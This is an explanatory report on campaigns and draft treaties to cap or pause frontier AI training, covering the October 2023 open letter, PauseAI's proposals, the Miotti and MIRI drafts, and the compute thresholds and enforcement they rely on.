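# The call for a binding international treaty on frontier AI

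## The open letter of October 2023

Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have asked governments to conclude a binding international treaty that limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under most of the proposals, a developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would need permission to continue or would have to stop. As of December 2026, states have not concluded such a treaty. A small group of forecasters and AI specialists made one of the earliest public appeals for one in an open letter released in October 2023, just before the first global summit on AI safety, held in Britain.

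### Why its supporters want a treaty

The case for a treaty begins with competition. A company that stops training larger models falls behind those that continue, and a state that halts its own industry lets its rivals take the lead. Each might prefer that everyone stop but still see no point in stopping alone.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt, have roughly estimated how soon rivals would reach the present frontier after a pause. If the United States paused alone, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues fear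 superintelligence, AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, but concede that nobody knows how far the frontier is from that. They cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation but runs an AI company, xAI, in the belief that the race would go on without him.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for international rules, gives two further reasons. The harm from a dangerous system would not stop at the border of the country that built it. The supply chain for AI hardware is also global, so a government would probably need help from others to check compliance.

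None of this shows that a treaty is achievable. Scholefield and colleagues also describe researchers who consider ratification infeasible in the short to medium term because of great-power rivalry and the slowness of treaty-making. These researchers would rather strengthen existing codes of conduct, standards and declarations. Advocates of a treaty reply that such voluntary instruments have not produced the oversight that other high-risk industries face. A pledge matters when a competitor pulls ahead, but a developer can drop it at that point.

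### Compute, and what makes a treaty binding

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to figures used by Scher and colleagues. Treaty drafters like this measure because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which gives regulators an early indication of risk before anyone has tested the model. Compute also requires physical chips, which inspectors can count and which come from a concentrated supply chain. The link between compute and capability is empirical and could weaken, so Scholefield and colleagues treat compute as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look.

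A compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which a ban, a licence requirement or monitoring begins to apply. A threshold that triggers a ban is called a compute cap.

A binding treaty creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing it is not enough. States have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with those three values.

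The convention does not limit the training of frontier models, which the treaty campaigners want to restrict. According to the newsletter article *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, it has exceptions for national security, defence, and research and development on systems that are not yet available. The last exception would normally cover a company training a new frontier model for as long as the model stayed in the laboratory.

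The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a three-month waiting period. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page still listed only that ratification and 21 signatures. The signatories include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

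### What the letter proposes

Tolga Bilge led the initiative. He was then a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen and a "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The organisers' press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (PRWeb, 2023), names four others on the team: Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety; Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute; Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect; and Siméon Campos, a co-founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI. They released the letter on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened.

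The signatories want governments to develop and ratify a treaty to address the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, which they say include misuse, systemic risks and loss of control. They want it to prevent what the press release calls the "unchecked escalation of AI capabilities" while preserving the benefits of AI for everyone. The letter proposes four components for the treaty.

The letter first calls for global thresholds on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and a procedure for lowering them over time. Better methods and data yield the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models every year. The letter contains no figure for the threshold and no timetable for lowering it.

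It is also unclear what would happen at the compute threshold. The organisers' press release mentions "limits on the amount of computation", which suggests a cap. Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent signatory, proposed in his accompanying statement that companies designing systems above some level of compute should have to show that these are safe. Bengio's rule would let developers cross the threshold if they had good enough evidence of safety, while a cap would not. A letter that allows both readings can attract more signatures, but it leaves the central decision to the negotiators.

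The second component is a "CERN for AI Safety". CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for research that states fund jointly. The signatories want a laboratory that pools money, expertise and knowledge for AI safety and also gives states a shared platform for developing safe AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a "CERN for AI", in which states might share the cost of a large computing cluster, from a "CERN for AI Safety", which would concentrate on understanding AI systems and controlling their behaviour. The letter uses the second name, but its proposal also includes some of the development role of the first. Gary Marcus, another signatory, wrote in his statement that he had wanted "a CERN for AI" since 2017. The difference matters for the rest of the treaty because a joint laboratory that builds frontier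 models may need an exemption from the thresholds.

The letter's third component, "safe APIs", is missing from the press release, which lists only the other three. An API (application programming interface) lets outsiders use a model over the internet while the model stays on its developer's servers. The signatories propose opening access to models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits, to weaken the incentive to race. The reasoning is that a country or company that can already use good models has less need to build its own.

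The tools for estimating those safe limits, however, are poor. Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. There is also a political difficulty, because whoever hosts the model can cut off access. A government worried about depending on a foreign supplier would therefore keep much of its motive for building a model at home.

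The last component is an international commission to monitor compliance. The organisers compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI had made the same comparison that spring, when the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reported its suggestion that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. The letter does not specify what the commission could inspect or what would happen if it caught a state cheating, and without those rules a treaty would restrain only states that were willing to comply.

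The letter was only four short paragraphs long and far from a treaty, so the organisers' immediate request was modest. They asked governments to set up a working group at the summit, with broad international support, to develop a blueprint.

### Who signed

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave the letter most of its scientific credibility. Other signatories included Bart Selman, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Marcus, a cognitive scientist; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Two signatories held positions at leading AI companies. Victoria Krakovna was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser sat on the board of Anthropic. The press release does not indicate that either company endorsed the letter.

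Yi Zeng's signature matters because he is a leading Chinese specialist in AI safety and governance, and a treaty of this kind would achieve little without China. He had recently briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, and he wrote that action had to start with the major AI powers. But he signed as a researcher, so his signature is not evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

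Geoffrey Odlum, a retired American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, made the historical argument for the proposal. He called it "feasible, practical, and achievable" and thought that only political will was lacking. He cited the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedents for enforceable and verifiable rules, but these treaties differ in how well compliance can be checked. Parties to the chemical weapons treaty can demand a challenge inspection when they suspect a violation, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. An AI treaty modelled on the biological one would leave each side guessing whether the other was complying, which is the situation the letter's supporters want to escape.

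The organisers' list of notable signatories does not include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, or the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The letter cites warnings from all three and refers to the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The statement's signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but someone can hold that view and still oppose a treaty.

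### The claim about AI researchers

The organisers also write that half of AI researchers see more than a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe. They link to a survey of people who had published at major machine-learning conferences, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* In that survey, 48% of respondents gave a chance of *at least* 10% to a long-run outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". So "half" is nearly right, but "more than" is wrong. The difference matters because people tend to choose round numbers in surveys, so many respondents may have answered exactly 10%.

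The same data also support a calmer headline. The median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. AI Impacts asked separately about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median there was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for a failure to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different groups of about 150 or 160 people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the reversal shows how rough these estimates are. Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded.

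*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey published a few months after the letter, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The 38%, which Scher and colleagues cite, comes from a question with the same "extremely bad" wording as in 2022. The share on that question fell from 48% to 38%, and the letter's "half" is now at the top of the range. A large minority of the specialists who answer such surveys see a risk of at least one in ten. That is a good reason for governments to take the subject seriously, though it does not show how many of these researchers would want a compute cap.

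### The pause letter of March 2023

The better-known open letter of 2023 had come out seven months earlier. In it, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark, Krakovna and Tallinn had helped to found, asked "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories included Bengio and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

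The pause letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It contained no design for a treaty. Its threshold was hard to apply because a developer cannot be sure before training whether a system will be more powerful than GPT-4, although it can budget its compute in advance. The leading laboratories did not pause. Musk signed the letter and launched xAI the same year, a clear example of the competition problem that the treaty's advocates describe.

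Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote in TIME that the pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. The October letter partly addresses his objection, since its thresholds would have no expiry date and would tighten over time. But a laboratory can stop a training run immediately, while states need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and the models improve in the meantime.

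### The organisers' own draft

Bilge was also the lead author of a draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which the press release presents as a first attempt at a concrete blueprint. Unlike the letter, the draft gives figures for its compute thresholds. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a new international institution, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, would develop any model that takes more than 10²³ FLOP. The laboratory would also study AI safety and the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the draft prohibits development, even by the joint laboratory. At least in name, the draft's International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission corresponds to the commission in the letter.

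These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 used about 40 times the compute at which the joint laboratory takes over, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about 50 times, so neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI could have trained its model under the TAISC. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP but lets private companies develop them. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on the day the letter came out, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the level at which the TAISC forbids them.

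The joint laboratory is the most debatable part of the design. It would give states a lawful way to pursue the benefits of stronger models and might draw technical talent to the institutions that oversee the treaty. But it would also hold the world's most capable systems, with whatever dangers they carry, and rival governments would have to trust one another inside it. Scholefield and colleagues chose not to exempt any international research institute from the rules of the treaty they propose.

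The TAISC still had some influence. Two days after the letter appeared, Miotti (2023) proposed another draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It incorporates some of the TAISC's principles, and its main provision is a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold.

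## PauseAI's proposal and the first draft treaties

The campaign group PauseAI had been asking for a halt for five months when the October letter came out. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job as head of a software company on hold. The group has stayed small. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that it has received about $600,000 in funding since 2023 and has an organised presence in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

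### What PauseAI asks for

In a proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) calls for every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the IAEA. The agency would have to approve each deployment of a model, after testing it for dangerous capabilities, and each new training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Many laptops can run a model that small, so the agency would be licensing university projects as well as frontier laboratories.

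The central demand is a ban on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

The capability test is meant to catch small models that perform like large ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, outperforms GPT-4 but stays under both numerical limits, with 671 billion parameters and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. But regulators would struggle to apply a capability test in time. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page on the dangers of its own proposal, acknowledges that it is hard to predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

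PauseAI sets no standard for the safety guarantee. It accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, and holds that in that case the pause should be permanent. It considers even a controllable superintelligence too powerful for one company or country, and says it would need "strong democratic control".

To detect forbidden training runs, PauseAI would track GPUs (the chips used for training), reward whistleblowers, monitor energy use and financial transactions, and inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Chips might also report their own location and workload. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* lists gaps in these methods, such as underground data centres that satellites can miss and chip firmware that owners can tamper with. The group is still optimistic because training takes so much hardware. By its figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips costing $10,000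 each, or $250 million in total, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

That concentration also gives PauseAI a second route if diplomacy fails. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the whole industry would have to pause if Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or ASML stopped supplying it, so campaigners can lobby those companies and their governments directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, sets out a longer plan for restricting access to compute, called a "Compute Pause Button".

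### How the proposal has changed

On 4 February 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris, PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked instead for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". The limit hardly changed. The parameter and compute tests stayed the same, and the capability test became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was about what GPT-4 had scored when OpenAI released it. An exam score is easier to check than a general comparison with GPT-4, but it reveals little about whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network.

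PauseAI's proposed route to a treaty changed more. If every UN member must sign, any one of them can block the treaty by refusing. In the 2025 text PauseAI therefore wanted a new, faster process that involved both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It also wanted "buy-in from all countries", but did not explain how to get this without giving each country a veto. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so other countries cannot bind the United States or China by outvoting them.

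In a version dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) named the agency the AI Safety Agency and reintroduced vetoes at a later stage. A sufficiently large coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe, for example because they objected to the values its makers had given it. Proof of safety would therefore no longer be enough to end the pause.

### A treaty with a compute cap

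The draft treaty Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil in November 2023 is stricter than PauseAI's proposal and much closer to a legal text. Its fourteen articles include a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's threshold. The ban covers developing, possessing and using such systems, including military ones, so states would have to withdraw existing models above the cap. Developers could continue working on systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP if they followed national rules on matters such as information security and outside audits.

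Miotti would also have states prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use. He defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a strict government could argue that products already on sale meet that definition. Each state would have to rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the compute cap.

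The enforcement provisions are weaker. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, but they promise only to negotiate in good faith over outside investigators and a permanent agency. They would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. This makes it easy to start, but ratification by two small countries without an AI industry would achieve nothing. A party could leave on six months' notice by declaring that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. Once established, the agency could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

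### A pause that depends on an audit

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, preferred a pause that begins only when examiners find a danger. It first proposed this in TIME in 2024, according to its *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, and the full design followed in March 2025. Under this Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer that crosses a compute threshold could continue, but AI safety institutes (public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute) would examine the model at intervals during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the threshold. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use.

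A conditional pause restricts developers little until something looks wrong, which should make it easier for governments to accept. But the burden of proof is a problem. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they order a pause only when the institutes determine that it does. An institute may well be unable to reach either conclusion. A high test score does not settle the matter, since a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help an amateur build a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers, though they accept that nobody can yet prove how a system reaches its conclusions.

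Another question is which country's institute decides. The most thorough tests need access to secret material, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. An American institute might then have to stop an American company just as the company was pulling ahead. If the institute let it continue, foreign governments would have to trust that decision. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but five organisations there together did similar work.

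A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would become illegal a quarter of the way through under Miotti's cap. PauseAI's rules would stop it only if someone foresaw how capable the model would be. The conditional treaty would let the developer finish it unless an institute objected.

### How fast a cap must fall

The October letter called for thresholds that fall over time but gave no timetable. Suppose that algorithmic progress makes training *k* times more efficient each year. A model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C/kᵗ* after *t* years, so a cap of *C* must fall to *C/kᵗ* by then to keep the same capability out of reach. The table applies this to PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

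| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| *k* = 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| *k* = 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² |

A *k* of 3 fits older research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a newer estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where they measured the gain by direct observation and found a median of about 10-fold a year. With *k* = 10, the cap has to fall a thousandfold in three years, to the level below which Article IV of a later draft, from If Anyone Builds It, would leave training unsupervised.

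That number is too uncertain to write into a treaty, however. The direct estimates run from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues themselves call them unreliable. If the cap fell 400-fold a year, after three years it would be about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a gaming computer can perform in a few hours.

*k* is also unlikely to be a single number. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* indicate that efficiency gains depend on scale. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been as little as 20-fold. Most of the measured gain at larger scales came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. A cap that fell by a fixed fraction each year would be too strict for a while and then, after the next such jump, too loose.

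That favours regular review over a formula. Miotti's draft has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year, but if *k* is 10, a cap that was right at one annual meeting would be ten times too high by the next. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 1.5-fold. Diplomats rarely work that fast, so the power to revise thresholds would probably have to go to a technical body, as Scholefield and colleagues propose.

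The problem gets harder over a longer period because chips improve too. If *k* stays at 3 and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, training becomes almost a million times cheaper in a decade. A run that costs $1 billion now would then cost about $1,000, and no inspector could find it.

PauseAI proposes slowing progress in AI hardware and algorithms. It would consider limiting advances in chip design and in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, and restricting publication of algorithms that make training or running models more efficient. In 2024 it compared the publication limits with bans on illegal pornography, and in 2026 with restrictions on dangerous biological research. Neither comparison fits well, because an algorithm's danger may not be apparent when it is published. PauseAI's own example of a dangerous publication is the Transformer,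 which Google researchers presented in 2017 as a better method of machine translation, so a censor would have had to foresee what it would lead to.

### Compute spent after training

A cap on training compute may also miss part of what makes a model capable. Developers can get better answers from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. This takes compute at inference, the stage when people use the model. Daniel Tan argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI's strategy dates from a time when progress came from bigger training runs, and that gains now increasingly come from inference.

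*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can use more compute at inference. That hundredfold gap would undo two years of cuts to a cap at *k* = 10, or more than four years at *k* = 3. None of the EU, US and British compute thresholds that the paper reviews creates obligations for inference. Miotti's draft partly accounts for this by listing "new prompting techniques" among the reasons to revise the cap, but the cap still counts only the compute needed to develop a system.

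One reply is that extra inference helps only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many current techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute brings no improvement. As a possible fix, it suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for ordinary models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long inference. PauseAI's capability test would also cover such models, if someone could apply it in time.

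Controlling inference directly is harder. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case a treaty has to deal with. Inspectors who count chips would still have some control over large-scale inference, because it needs data centres too, but little over compact models that people run on their own machines. A training cap would therefore still have some use despite Tan's objection, but negotiators would have to set it lower than the training figures alone suggest.

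### Whether a pause could backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She expected alignment research to suffer if researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, and she expected work on more capable systems to move underground or to countries with looser rules. Chips would keep improving, perhaps 16-fold in ten years, and developers could use all that power at once when the pause ended. The resulting jump in capabilities might be too sudden to manage.

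PauseAI responds to each of these risks, with mixed success. To protect alignment research, the agency it proposes could approve some larger training runs if it could assure their safety. But researchers may need the larger models to learn how to assure safety, so the exemption could be hardest to use for the research that most needs it.

PauseAI relies on tracking chip sales and on Western control of the supply chain to prevent secret development. It thinks private groups could not secretly gather the resources until at least a decade after the big companies could. These barriers are real but eroding. PauseAI's own account of the supply chain describes the Chinese manufacturer SMIC as "catching up rapidly". States that refused to comply would face sanctions or, in extreme cases, military intervention, so the treaty would carry its own risk of war.

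To prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, PauseAI would also pause hardware improvements and lift the ban only when people know how to build safe AI. This works if the pause ends as planned, but it might instead end because a major power withdraws, which Miotti's draft would allow on six months' notice. That power would then have whatever better chips existed.

PauseAI concedes on its page that governments will not adopt its proposal exactly as written, and that a compromise, such as a national pause or a badly enforced international one, "might end up being worse than having no pause at all". Its only remedy is to be consistent and clear about what it wants, which is a weak safeguard because campaigners do not control the final text of a treaty. Belrose's argument raises the standard of enforcement that a treaty must meet to be better than nothing, though it does not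 show that every pause would do harm.

### A limit that the frontier has passed

When PauseAI began, GPT-4 was the frontier, and a ban on anything stronger would not have required anyone to give up a product. The same ban would now cover products already released. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.65. By their conversion, GPT-5 can handle tasks that take people nearly 50 times as long as the tasks GPT-4 could handle. Even GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, scores slightly above the original GPT-4, and developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.

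If the old limit applied only to new training, companies could keep selling models far above it while nobody could train a safer replacement of the same strength. If it also applied to use, as Miotti's cap does, governments would have to take systems away from businesses, public services and a great many ordinary users. Supporters can defend such a rollback, but it differs from PauseAI's 2023 demand and would be much harder to win.

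The alternative is a new limit near the present frontier, and PauseAI's public language has moved in that direction. Da Rui and Fournes say they want a global moratorium on training "the most capable systems", but that PauseAI does not typically write policy, which leaves others to set the exact limit. A higher limit would be easier to accept but would provide less protection. PauseAI argues that an early pause leaves room for imperfect enforcement. A state that secretly exceeded a GPT-4 limit tenfold would probably end up with a system like those that already exist, whereas exceeding a limit at today's frontier by the same factor could produce a system more capable than any that people have tested.

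## Draft agreements to prevent superintelligence

Because a limit pegged to one model quickly becomes outdated, campaigners in 2025 increasingly asked governments to prevent superintelligence instead. Miotti's 2023 draft had already banned superintelligence, but as a supplement to a compute cap. In 2025 the ban became the main demand, and the cap became a means of enforcing it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions for uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow. It leaves governments to choose the prohibitions, so they could meet the deadline with a short list of bans that hardly affect the frontier companies. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October, and tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence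 until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its target is clear, but it sets no deadline and contains no test for whether a company is getting close to superintelligence.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a draft treaty to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency that answers to a council of 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would decide most matters by majority vote.

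The version that Scher and colleagues released that November, and published in conference proceedings in July 2026, has a council made up of the United States and China, which could admit other members later. Every council decision needs consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees, so the other parties would have to accept new obligations without a vote.

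The small council also weakens inspections. If a member suspects a secret project, it can request a "challenge inspection", and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But that decision needs consensus, and the draft makes no exception for sites in the United States or China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the 15 could order one. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this, and the technical body would give both of them everything it collects.

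### The limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build one. The limits work as follows:

- below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site;
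- above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body can exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

MIRI's draft sets the same cap as Miotti's, and DeepSeek-R1's training compute was about four times that cap. Miotti would have withdrawn existing models above the cap, but MIRI's draft lets people keep using them. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not recall those. The draft instead bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. A company could keep running DeepSeek-R1 but could add only about a fortieth of its original training compute.

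The head of the technical body could change these limits immediately in an emergency, which is much faster than the yearly meeting in Miotti's draft. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either the United States or China could undo a tightening that the other thought essential. To learn when to change the limits, the technical body would test models trained below the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before.

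### Why the draft also counts chips

Enforcing a training limit requires knowing where the computers are. Within 120 days, each party would have to locate every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Manufacturers could continue making AI chips only if inspectors could track each one from the factory to a declared site.

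The number 16 makes sense only alongside the training limits. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. Real training runs fall short of the peak. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶:

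10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

This assumes that the chips run without a break. With 16-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, both times double. Larger groups of chips are much faster:

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days |
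| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The chip limit restricts how fast anyone can compute without monitoring, and the training limit restricts how much computing may go into one model. Without the chip limit, the owner of 1,000 unregistered chips could break the training limit in under two weeks, before anyone had much chance to notice. A registered data centre with 10,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, which would be lawful if there were only a chip limit. The chip limit protects the lower threshold less, because 16 unmonitored chips can reach it in a week.

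Algorithmic progress would erode the two-year margin. If training became three times more efficient each year, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 to about five after the first year and to fewer than two after the second to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it proved possible.

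### Limits on research

Like PauseAI's proposal, the draft would slow AI research itself. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, the design of better AI chips, and methods that would undermine verification. Parties would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

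A division of the technical body would decide where the boundaries lie. It would have a great deal of discretion, because a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. But whether this is compatible with free speech is unsettled. The government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be a harder case, because much of it is already public and has ordinary commercial uses.

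### Enforcement, and a staged start

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They could pressure violators with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could disrupt the project by cyberattack, seizure of chips or military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review such an action only afterwards. It would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

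Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and a country that never joined the agreement has not accepted a broader reading. They also cite Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Those strikes are evidence that states will use force against a technology they fear, but not that other states consider this lawful.

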